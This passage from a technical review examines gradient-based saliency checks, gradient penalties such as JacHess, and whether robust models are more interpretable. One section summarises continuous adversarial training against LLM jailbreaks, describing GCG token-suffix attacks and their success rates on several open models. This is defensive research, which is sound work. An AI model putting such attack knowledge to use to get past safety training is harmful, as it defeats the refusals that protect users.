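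Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, barely changed even when all the weights were random. For an X-ray of a hand, it produced practically indistinguishable maps from a model trained to estimate bone age and from a random network. Adebayo and colleagues noted that such maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

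Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After many layers were randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible in their maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. When the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because these methods multiply the gradient by the input, so bright pixels get large scores from almost any gradient. In a text model, a word with an unusually long vector would get large scores for the same reason, whether or not the model had learned anything about it.

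Whether a method passes the weight-randomization test can depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. Passing also doesn't show that a method's scores are accurate, because scores that change with the weights can still be wrong about both the trained model and the random one.

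Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, brought these checks to text, with four datasets and four pretrained encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa. On top of each encoder they trained a small classification network, then trained a second model that differed only in that network's random starting weights. The two models gave the same label on 88% to 98% of texts. For texts on which they agreed, Zafar and colleagues compared the top quarter of the words by importance, using the Jaccard similarity:

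$$J(A,B) = 100\times\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|} .$$

If two sets of five words share four, their similarity is 4/6, or 67%. If each set were a random quarter of the words in a long text, the similarity would be about 14%. The researchers also compared the first model with an "untrained" version whose classification network had random weights. Besides gradient methods, they tested SHAP, which estimates each word's average contribution by dropping many combinations of words.

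| Method | Two trained models, different starting weights | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Gradient scores from two nearly equivalent classifiers agreed no more than those from a trained and an untrained classifier. Only SHAP clearly separated the two cases.

To make the untrained model, however, Zafar and colleagues randomised only the classification network and kept the first model's encoder, including any layers that training had adjusted. The trained and untrained models therefore had identical encoders, while the encoders of the two trained models may have differed after training. This probably makes the figures in the last column higher than a fully random model would give. The result still shows that the gradient's ranking depends heavily on the encoder and little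 on what the classification network has learned. The disagreement between the two trained models is weaker evidence against the methods, because the models may rely on different words when, for example, several words in a review praise the film.

Zafar and colleagues also ran a deletion test on both models. For BERT on SST-2, they had to mask 22% of the words in SHAP's order before the trained model's label changed, compared with 61% in random order. On the untrained model, the figures were 26% and 49%. SHAP can do well on the untrained model and still be faithful, because even a random classification network computes its output from the words, and an accurate method should find the words that influence it. But researchers who reported only the 26% could easily mistake it for a sign that the model had learned something. Zafar and colleagues recommend running any fidelity measure on an untrained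 model first, as a baseline for the trained model's score.

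## How gradient penalties work and how much robustness they add

Training a model can also use the gradient that scores a word's importance. A gradient penalty adds the size of a gradient to the loss, the number that training reduces, so training favours models whose loss barely changes when the input changes slightly. These penalties usually make text classifiers somewhat more robust, but the gains vary widely, and some of the apparent robustness is higher accuracy on ordinary text.

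### From the worst nearby input to a penalty

Suppose an adversary may move an input $x$ by any step $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ and wants to raise the loss $L$ as far as possible. Training a model with weights $\theta$ to withstand this adversary means solving

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta).$$

Finding the worst step exactly is hard, so we replace the loss with its first-order approximation, $L(x)+\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$. The dot product is largest when the step points along the gradient and uses its full length, $\delta=\varepsilon\,\nabla_x L/\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert$. Substituting this step gives

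$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert.$$

Under this approximation, training a model on the worst nearby input is the same as adding a gradient penalty with weight $\varepsilon$. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived this result for several ways of measuring the size of a step. If each coordinate can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst step moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The fast gradient sign method, a standard way of making adversarial images, uses this step.

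Adversarial training often averages the loss on each original example with the loss on an attacked copy. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, to first order, this average equals the ordinary loss plus $\varepsilon/2$ times the size of the gradient. In their experiments on images, adversarial training and training with this gradient penalty behaved alike, and a network's average gradient size closely tracked its vulnerability to attack.

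A classifier with two inputs shows how far the approximation can be trusted. Let $w=(2,1)$, and let the probability of the correct label be $p=1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. The loss is $-\log p$. At $x=(1,1)$, $w\cdot x$ is 3, $p$ is 0.953 and the loss is 0.049. The gradient of the loss with respect to $x$ is $-(1-p)\,w$, and its length is $0.047\times\sqrt{5}=0.106$.

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Worst loss by the formula | True worst loss | Label at the worst point |
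|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.060 | Correct |
| 0.5 | 0.102 | 0.142 | Correct |
| 1.5 | 0.208 | 0.886 | Wrong |

The formula is nearly exact for a short step, but at a radius of 1.5 it predicts a modest rise in the loss even though the adversary has already changed the label. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) therefore gives three conditions that together make a network robust: the loss must be well below the level at which the label changes, the gradient must be small, and the first-order approximation must have a small error. A gradient penalty directly reduces only the size of the gradient, although the paper reports evidence that its own version also reduces the approximation error.

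Tiny changes can do a lot of damage because networks have many inputs. If an output is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs and every weight has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, roughly what common initialisation schemes produce, an adversary who moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the output by $d\times\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. That is $10\varepsilon$ for 100 inputs and $100\varepsilon$ for 10,000. A text of 50 tokens with 768 numbers each has 38,400 inputs. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows at this rate in many common networks before training, and found in image experiments that it persisted after training unless the penalty was strong.

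They also found that gradients on the training images differed strikingly from those on the test images. Away from its training data, a network's gradients may revert to something like what they were before training. A small penalty at the end of training therefore doesn't guarantee small gradients on new inputs, so anyone reporting that a model has become less sensitive should measure its gradients on held-out data.

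### Which derivatives to penalise

Gradient penalties predate interest in adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to do better on unseen data and reasoned that small changes in the input should not change the output. Backpropagation computes derivatives by working backwards through a network. Their method uses it twice, once to find the gradient with respect to the input and again to find how that gradient depends on the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived the method as a defence against attacks on image classifiers.

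Rifai and colleagues penalised a different derivative in 2011. Their contractive autoencoder learns a representation $h$ from which it can reconstruct the input. It penalises the size of the Jacobian of $h$, the matrix of derivatives of every number in $h$ with respect to every input. This penalty needs no labels and acts on the representation itself. The reconstruction term counteracts it, because a representation that never changed couldn't be used to tell inputs apart.

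The chain rule connects the two approaches. If a classifier computes its output from $h$, then

$$\nabla_x L = J_h(x)^\top\,\nabla_h L,$$

where $J_h(x)$ is the Jacobian of the representation and $\nabla_h L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Double backpropagation penalises the product, while a contractive penalty acts on $J_h$ alone. One can also penalise $\nabla_h L$ alone, but $J_h$ may then grow. These penalties have different effects on the representation, so "trained with a gradient penalty" is an incomplete description of a model.

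### The gaps between words

All these derivatives describe the effect of small changes to the input, but words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. A gradient penalty for text therefore has to act on the word vectors or on an inner layer, where derivatives exist.

That solves the mathematical problem, but in practice replacing a word can move the input far beyond the region where the penalty has flattened the loss. Suppose the nearest vector to "loan" is that of "mortgage", at a distance of 2, and training has made the loss almost flat within 0.1 of "loan". That region contains no other word, and replacing "loan" with "mortgage" moves the input 20 times as far as the region extends.

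Increasing the radius until it reaches other words causes two further problems. The first-order approximation becomes less accurate, as the last row of the table shows. Distance between word vectors is also a poor measure of whether a change should matter. The vectors reflect the contexts in which words occur, so "good" and "bad" may lie close together, and a sentiment classifier whose output stayed the same throughout a region containing both would be wrong about one of them.

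A model whose output changes little near each word's embedding may also vary less between words, so the gradient penalty could help with real substitutions. Testing this requires experiments that replace actual words.

### A penalty on the last hidden layer

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, ran such experiments with classifiers of reviews and other short texts. They start from the Jacobian of the model's output $y$ with respect to its input $x$. A small change $p_x$ in the input changes the output by about $\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}p_x$, so a small Jacobian means a stable output. But the input consists of discrete words, and they left a penalty on it to future work. Their actual training loss penalises a different derivative:

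$$\mathcal{L} = L + \lambda\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right\rVert_2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $h$ is the layer just before the output.

Their model is a convolutional network. It looks up a 300-dimensional word2vec vector for each word and slides 384 filters over the sentence, each covering three, four or five words at a time. For each filter, it keeps only the highest value across the sentence, which is called max pooling. These 384 values form $h$, a representation of the whole sentence, and a final layer turns $h$ into label probabilities $p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$.

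We can work out the penalised gradient exactly. Let $y$ now stand for the correct label as a vector with a 1 in its place and zeros elsewhere. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the scores $Wh+b$ is $p-y$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=W^\top(p-y).$$

The word vectors and filters do not appear in this formula except through their effect on $h$. The penalty therefore places no direct limit on how much $h$ moves when a word changes. With two labels, the formula becomes even simpler. If $w$ is the difference between the rows of $W$ for the correct and the wrong label, and $p$ is the probability of the correct one, the loss for one example is

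$$-\log p+\lambda\,(1-p)\,\lVert w\rVert.$$

Training can reduce the penalty by making $w$ shorter, much as ordinary penalties on large weights do, or by making the model more confident in the correct label. Confidence can rise without any gain in robustness. For example, with $w=(2,1)$ again, no bias term and $h=(1,1)$, the gradient's length is 0.106. If the earlier layers double every $h$, this one becomes $(2,2)$, $p$ rises to 0.998 and the length falls to 0.0055, about a nineteenth of what it was. But doubling $h$ doesn't change the sign of $w\cdot h$, so every text, masked or not, keeps the label it had before.

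Lyu, Huang and Liang had noticed the same dependence on confidence in their own penalty and considered it an advantage, because the penalty weakens where the model is already doing well. That is reasonable if the aim is to avoid constraining the model unnecessarily, but it is a drawback when gradient size is used to measure robustness, since confident models will score well whether or not their labels are stable.

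Li and colleagues measured robustness directly by randomly replacing words in the test texts with a placeholder, giving each word a 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% chance of replacement. They also trained on film reviews and tested on product reviews, and vice versa. They compared the penalty with ordinary training and with dropout, which sets random parts of $h$ to zero during training. In the table, "best" means the highest accuracy among the three dropout rates or the four penalty weights they tried.

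| Test | Ordinary training | Best dropout | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR), 30% of words masked | 76.5% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Subjective or objective sentences (Subj), 30% masked | 89.8% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| Product reviews (CR), 30% masked | 77.9% | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), 30% masked | 77.8% | 78.2% | 78.8% |
| Trained on film reviews, tested on product reviews | 67.5% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
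| Trained on product reviews, tested on film reviews | 61.0% | 62.2% | 62.5% |

The penalty did best in every row, but never by more than 0.6 points over dropout. When the model moved from film to product reviews, dropout alone accounted for 4.1 of the 4.5 points gained. The comparison slightly favours the penalty because it had four chances to produce the best score, while dropout had three and ordinary training had one. Li and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance. The consistency across datasets is better evidence than any one result. On all four datasets, the penalty and dropout together did better at the highest noise level than either did alone.

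The penalty was cheap. Training on SST took 35 to 40 minutes instead of about 30. It was also easy to overdo, as the SST results show:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | No words masked | 30% masked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 77.8% | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 84.5% | 78.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 84.2% | 78.6% | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 82.5% | 77.6% | 4.9 |
| 1 | 82.2% | 77.3% | 4.9 |

The models trained with the two strongest penalties lost the fewest points to masking, so by one definition they were the most robust. But they were less accurate than the ordinary model, even on the masked texts. A classifier that always gave the same answer would lose no points to masking, so researchers who report greater stability also need to report accuracy on both the original and the altered texts.

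Li and colleagues measure only accuracy. They don't try to name the dimensions of $h$, probe it, or test explanations of the model's predictions, and they make no claim about interpretability. The "robust representations" in their title are ones from which a classifier makes slightly fewer errors on noisy text.

### Penalising the inner layers

Jukić and Šnajder (2024), in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, took the route that Li and colleagues had left aside. Their method, JacHess, works on pretrained transformers and penalises how strongly each layer's representation responds to changes in the word vectors:

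$$\Omega=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\Bigl(\lVert J^{(k)}\rVert_F+\sum_{d\in D^{(k)}}\lVert H_d^{(k)}\rVert_F\Bigr).$$

Here $J^{(k)}$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ with respect to the word vectors, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. $H_d^{(k)}$ is the Hessian of the layer's dimension $d$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The Hessian measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes, so penalizing it addresses the first-order approximation error that a plain gradient penalty does not.

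Doubling $h$ would not reduce this penalty, because it would also double the Jacobian of $h$. But a network can reduce the penalty without changing its output by halving the values in an inner layer and doubling the weights applied to them, which halves that layer's Jacobian. A lower penalty therefore doesn't prove that the output is more stable.

Calculating these matrices in full would be far too slow. A hidden state in LLaMA-2 7B, the largest model they tested, has 4,096 dimensions, and each row of its Jacobian needs its own backward pass through the network. JacHess instead draws a random vector $v$ and uses the identity

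$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v^\top J\rVert^2=\lVert J\rVert_F^2,$$

which holds when the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Since $v^\top J$ is the gradient of the single number $v\cdot z$, where $z$ is the layer's output, each draw takes only one backward pass. For example, let $J$ have the rows $(1,2)$ and $(3,4)$, so that the squared entries add up to 30. If the entries of $v$ are random signs, then $v=(1,1)$ gives $v^\top J=(4,6)$, with squared length 52, and $v=(1,-1)$ gives $(-2,-2)$, with squared length 8. The other two choices repeat these values, and the average is 30. Each dimension has its own Hessian, so JacHess estimates those of only ten randomly chosen dimensions per layer in each training batch.

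Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned BERT, LLaMA-2 7B and three sizes of OPT, a family of open language models, on eight of the nine tasks in GLUE, a standard benchmark of language understanding. To test robustness, they corrupted up to 20% of the tokens. They did this by replacing tokens with a marker for unknown words, according to Jukić's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, which expands on the method. The table gives average GLUE scores multiplied by 100, and its last two columns give the losses calculated from those scores.

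| Model | Clean text, ordinary | Clean text, JacHess | 20% corrupted, ordinary | 20% corrupted, JacHess | Loss, ordinary | Loss, JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 78.3 | 67.1 | 72.9 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| OPT 125M | 69.4 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 70.4 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| OPT 1.3B | 82.6 | 84.6 | 74.3 | 80.2 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.4 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 86.8 | 89.5 | 78.6 | 82.9 | 8.2 | 6.6 |

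These gains are larger than those of Li and colleagues, and JacHess scored higher on corrupted text for every model. But it also scored higher on clean text, which accounts for 2.7 points of its 4.3-point lead on corrupted text with LLaMA-2 and the whole lead with OPT 6.7B. JacHess improved OPT 6.7B without making it less sensitive to missing words, while the smallest OPT model lost less than half as much to corruption as it did without JacHess.

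The scores in the table also come from a version of JacHess that applies the penalty to extra unlabelled texts (1,000, according to the thesis), which ordinary fine-tuning did not use. With only the training texts, JacHess averaged 87.6 for LLaMA-2 on clean text, compared with 86.8 for ordinary fine-tuning. The thesis also reports a score of 87.5 for continuing the model's pretraining on unlabelled text from the task, with no smoothness penalty. A fair estimate is therefore that smoothness adds closer to one point than three to this model's accuracy, unless the penalty can also use unlabelled text.

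When Jukić and Šnajder penalized only the Jacobian and left out the Hessian terms, the average score on clean text differed from ordinary fine-tuning by between −0.5 and +1.2 points across the five models. With ten Hessians per layer, the gain was between 2.0 and 4.5 points. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from limiting curvature, not from smaller gradients alone. Using 50 Hessians per layer gave lower scores than using ten.

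The choice of layers also mattered. JacHess gives the largest weights to layers that were already smooth after pretraining, to preserve that pattern. Giving the largest weights to the least smooth layers instead lowered LLaMA-2's average from 89.5 to 81.9, compared with 86.8 with no penalty. All five models did worse this way than with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the sensitivity in those layers is evidently useful, which would make sense if they have to separate texts that differ by a single word.

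Jukić and Šnajder also compared JacHess with Cross-Hölder regularisation, a method from computer vision that penalises the first and second derivatives of the final scores only. When they added random noise to the word vectors, the Cross-Hölder model was no more stable than an ordinarily fine-tuned one, while JacHess kept more of its accuracy. They suspect JacHess did better because it penalises the inner layers.

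JacHess also improved the models' predicted probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, so a correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. Across six tasks with two possible answers, the score fell from 0.167 to 0.089 for LLaMA-2 and from 0.189 to 0.094 for OPT 6.7B. The score reflects both accuracy and calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For LLaMA-2, plots of calibration alone also showed better results with JacHess.

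Jukić's thesis makes a stronger claim, that penalties of this kind keep representations "stable and interpretable". The JacHess experiments measured robustness, accuracy and calibration. The results support "stable" for four of the five models, but the experiments did not test whether anyone can interpret the representations.

### Adversarial steps in embedding space

An alternative to penalising the gradient is to search for a harmful step and train on the result. A search with several steps can follow the curve of the loss instead of relying on a single first-order estimate. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied this approach to text classifiers in 2017 by adding a small adversarial step to the word vectors. They normalised the vectors first so that the model could not make a fixed-length step negligible by learning longer vectors. FreeLB and SMART later adapted the idea to fine-tuning pretrained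 transformers. FreeLB takes several steps for each batch and updates the model with the gradients from all of them. SMART penalises changes in the predicted probabilities when the word vectors move slightly, which requires no label.

Large language models have given the method a new purpose, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse. Searching for such prompts word by word during training is expensive. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues proposed continuous adversarial training (CAT), which searches among the word vectors instead. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe the training as follows:

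1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y$ and a safe answer.
2. Find the steps $\delta_i$, one for each token and each no longer than $\varepsilon$, that make the model most likely to give the harmful answer. Projected gradient descent does this by moving along the gradient repeatedly and shortening any step that exceeds the limit.
3. Update the model so that, with the altered vectors, it prefers the safe answer.
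4. Also train it on ordinary questions and answers, so that it remains useful.

They applied CAT to six open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and attacked them with real text. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with GCG, which adds an optimised string of tokens to the request. The win rate measures usefulness on ordinary instructions. It is the percentage of answers that a judge model prefers to those of an older reference model, adjusted for length.

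| Model | GCG success, original | GCG success, after CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% | 12.6% | 76.9% | 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% | 7.4% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% | 23.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 3.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 20.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% | 18.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

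Models trained on word vectors that no text can produce were thus much more resistant to attacks made of actual words. Fu and Wang also tried five other attacks on each model, including two that rewrite the whole request in fluent language, and CAT reduced the attacks' success rates in every case but one. The exception was GCQ, whose success rate against Llama 2 rose from 5.6% to 8.0% after the training.

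Some models became much less useful, with Mistral's win rate falling by 75 points. This matters because a model that refused everything would resist every attack. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial steps, because CAT both alters the word vectors and teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Separating the two effects would require a model trained on the same requests and safe answers with unaltered vectors, which Fu and Wang's main results do not include.

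Why should steps between words protect against changes of words? Fu and Wang offer a theoretical answer, using a simplified transformer that receives examples of a linear relationship and has to predict the next value. They prove an upper bound on its error under attack:

$$\text{error}\le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

$N$ is the number of examples in the prompt, and the attacker may move each of the last $M$ by up to $\rho$. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions, and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the steps in training. If the singular values stay fixed, a larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound.

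This result explains how training on changes made after the embedding can protect against changes made before it. It does not address the gaps between words, because the inputs in the simplified model are continuous vectors that an attacker can move by any small amount. The result is also only an upper bound, and the singular values may change when training uses a different radius. It covers only part of the problem, although Fu and Wang regard it as a clear explanation of CAT in real language models.

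They used the bound to design a variant, ER-CAT, which also penalises differences among the singular values. For Vicuna, it raised the win rate after training from 36.7% to 65.1%, but GCG's success also rose, from 12.6% to 16.4%. For Llama 3.1, the win rate fell further, from 45.7% to 29.7%. The variant also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more useful and less resistant. Changing the strength of the new penalty made little difference, so the evidence that the singular values caused the improvement is weak.

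Another way to deal with the gaps between words is to include some real words in the attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some token attacks to the continuous ones while keeping training time comparable. The continuous attacks produce adversarial examples with little compute, and the token attacks expose the model to inputs that a user could type.

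## Whether interpretability follows from robustness

Gradient penalties make most text models somewhat less sensitive to changes in their input. It takes a further step to conclude that these models are more interpretable:

1. Training with a gradient penalty makes a model less sensitive to small changes of input.
2. A model that is less sensitive to small changes of input is more interpretable.
3. Therefore, training with a gradient penalty makes a model more interpretable.

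People who infer interpretability from robustness seldom state the second premise, which connects the two. That premise could be about nameability, decodability, causal use or faithfulness, and each version needs its own argument.

### "Stable and interpretable"

Jukić uses the phrase "stable and interpretable" three times in a background chapter of the thesis, first to describe an ideal in which texts with similar meanings have similar representations. Jukić then credits recent work on smoother embeddings with keeping models stable and interpretable, and finally says that limiting how much a model's predictions change keeps its representations stable and interpretable. None of these passages defines "interpretable" or describes a test for it, and the last gives no argument for the step from predictions to representations.

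Two other passages suggest what Jukić might mean by interpretability. In a list of problems with large language models, Jukić discusses it together with consistency, noting that it is hard to understand why a model gives an answer and that a slight rewording can produce a very different one. Jukić later argues that smoother representations make confidence scores change gradually, which improves the "reliability and interpretability of model predictions". If this means that predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, the better calibration of JacHess is evidence for it. But calibration is a property of a model's outputs, and a model can be well calibrated even if nobody understands its representations. The thesis does not list interpretability among its contributions, so the phrase is better read as a passing remark than as a finding.

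### What limited curvature guarantees

A mathematical argument for the second premise concerns faithfulness. Suppose we explain a model's output $f$ near a text $x$ by its gradient. For a small step $\delta$, the predicted change in output is $\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$, which is inaccurate if the slope changes along the step.

If the curvature is at most $b$ everywhere within a radius $r$ of $x$, the slope can differ from its starting value by at most $bs$ after a distance $s$. Adding up these differences along a step of length at most $r$ gives

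$$\bigl|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\bigr|\le\int_0^r bs\,ds=\frac{br^2}{2}.$$

With $r=0.5$ and $b=4$, the explanation can be wrong by up to 0.5, which is half the scale if the output is a probability. Lowering $b$ to 1 reduces the maximum error to 0.125. Methods that penalise second derivatives, such as JacHess, can therefore make linear explanations more faithful.

A penalty on the gradient alone gives no such guarantee. For example, $f(x)=2x^2$ has a gradient of zero at $x=0$, so the penalty there is zero and the explanation predicts no change. But at a distance of 0.5, $f$ has risen by 0.5, the largest error possible with a curvature of 4.

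Even keeping the gradient's length below some limit $G$ throughout the region does not help much. The true and predicted changes are then each at most $Gr$ in size, but they can have opposite signs, so the error can approach $2Gr$. An explanation that assigns every word zero effect would be wrong by at most $Gr$, so small gradients give a tighter error bound for that explanation than for the one based on the gradient.

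The curvature bound is also hard to apply to text. It requires low curvature throughout the neighbourhood of the text being explained, but a penalty applies only at the training texts. Replacing a word can also take the input well outside that neighbourhood. If the vectors for "loan" and "mortgage" are 2 apart, a curvature of 1 allows an error of 2, which is larger than the whole range of a probability. To guarantee an error of at most 0.125 at that distance, the curvature would have to be no higher than 0.0625.

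Comparing curvature can also mislead when two models' outputs differ in scale. Multiplying an output by 0.1 reduces its curvature tenfold, but it also reduces every effect we want to explain tenfold, so the relative error stays the same. Anyone who uses curvature to compare the faithfulness of two models should therefore divide the errors by the size of the actual changes.

### Why robust image models have readable gradients

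Displayed as a picture, the input gradient of an ordinary image classifier usually looks like noise, while that of a robust classifier often traces the object in the image. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation that assumes real images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Small steps along this surface turn one realistic image into another, while steps off it add something like static.

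A two-dimensional example shows how a gradient penalty could make gradients more readable. Suppose every data point has the form $(t,0)$ and a classifier's score is $w\cdot x$ with $w=(1,5)$. The 5 never affects the score of a data point, but it accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of the gradient's squared length. The penalty applies equally to both directions. Shrinking the 1 worsens the classifier's fit to the data, but shrinking the 5 doesn't change it. Training with the penalty therefore removes the 5 and leaves a gradient that points along the data.

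Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, having a gradient that lies along the manifold is equivalent to having low sensitivity to steps off it. They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie along the part of the image that carries information about the label. For example, if the background carries no information about whether an animal is a cat or a dog, the gradient there is zero. They hypothesize that robust training brings deep networks closer to this ideal, and support this with experiments.

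Even on Srinivas and colleagues' account, more robustness makes gradients more readable only up to a point. In one experiment, they trained ResNet18 classifiers on small photographs with a gradient penalty and with other methods of smoothing, each at increasing strengths. They measured how readable the gradients were by comparing them with gradients from an image generator, which point in the direction that makes an image more probable. The similarity rose with the strength of the penalty, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. At high strengths, the classifiers also became insensitive to realistic differences between images, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Srinivas and colleagues call this "excessive robustness".

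A readable gradient is also not necessarily more faithful. In the two-dimensional example, $(1,5)$ exactly describes the first classifier, which would respond strongly to a step in the second direction. The penalty changes the classifier rather than correcting the explanation. People may find the new gradient more plausible because it resembles what they would look at themselves.

The theory does not carry over easily to text, because the gaps between words mean that every small step leads off the data. One could treat word substitutions as the realistic changes instead, but the proofs concern small steps along a continuous surface. Srinivas and colleagues also warn that when all of an input is relevant to the label, even an ideal classifier's gradient may highlight all of it. That could easily happen with a short review in which most words express an opinion.

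### Do robust models have fewer overlapping features?

In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that this overlap helps explain why small changes to the input can fool a network. If so, training for robustness might reduce the overlap and make the dimensions easier to name.

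Suppose a network stores 100 features evenly in 20 dimensions. Two features then typically have a cosine of about 0.2 or −0.2. On ordinary inputs only a few features are active, so they interfere little with one another. But an attacker can target one feature by changing the other 99 by 0.1 each, choosing the signs so that their effects on it add up. This change has a length of $0.1\times\sqrt{99}\approx1$, but it moves the reading of the target by $99\times0.1\times0.2\approx2$, twice as much as changing the target itself by 1 would.

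Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on toy networks of the same size, trained to reconstruct 100 inputs from 20 hidden values. When they made features rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and generally became more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs. In the reverse experiment, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average interference in ordinary networks was about twice that in robust ones.

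For ResNet18, whose true features are unknown, Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in for superposition. At the same sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the hidden states of more robust models more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but the hidden states of more robust models might also vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the measure is indirect, and that they had no way to change superposition in a real model and observe the effect on robustness.

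Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes networks discard the features that an attacker can most easily disturb. Elimadi tested this on artificial data with 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to only 0.2. After adversarial training, the toy network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. An ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

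The design made this outcome likely. The attacker could change each input by 10% of the average input length, which for these data is roughly 0.9 to 1.4. That is more than four times the largest value of a weak feature, so the attacker could erase or imitate such a feature, and storing it was of little use. Features in real data rarely separate so clearly into weak and strong.

If Elimadi's account also holds for larger models, nameability improves but decodability gets worse. The network represents fewer features, which leaves more room for those that remain, but a probe for a discarded feature would fail. Elimadi leaves open whether less superposition makes real models meaningfully more interpretable.

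Other evidence suggests that robust training does not always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer uses from the activity of a sparse autoencoder. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activity and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer, their measure is

$$\psi=\frac{F}{N},\qquad F=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Bigr).$$

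Four equally active features give $F=4$, so in a layer of two neurons $\psi$ is 2. If one of the four accounts for nearly all the activity, $F$ falls towards 1.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could increase $F$ while making image classifiers more robust, when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, $F$ fell. The reliability of $F$ depends on the quality of the autoencoder used to compute it, but the result at least shows that networks can become more robust without this measure of superposition falling.

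The link from superposition to vulnerability is also weaker than Gorton and Lewis's title suggests. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the formula for such an attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. The evidence so far comes from toy networks and image classifiers, so it is still unknown whether a gradient penalty reduces superposition in a language model.

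### Models with one property but not the other

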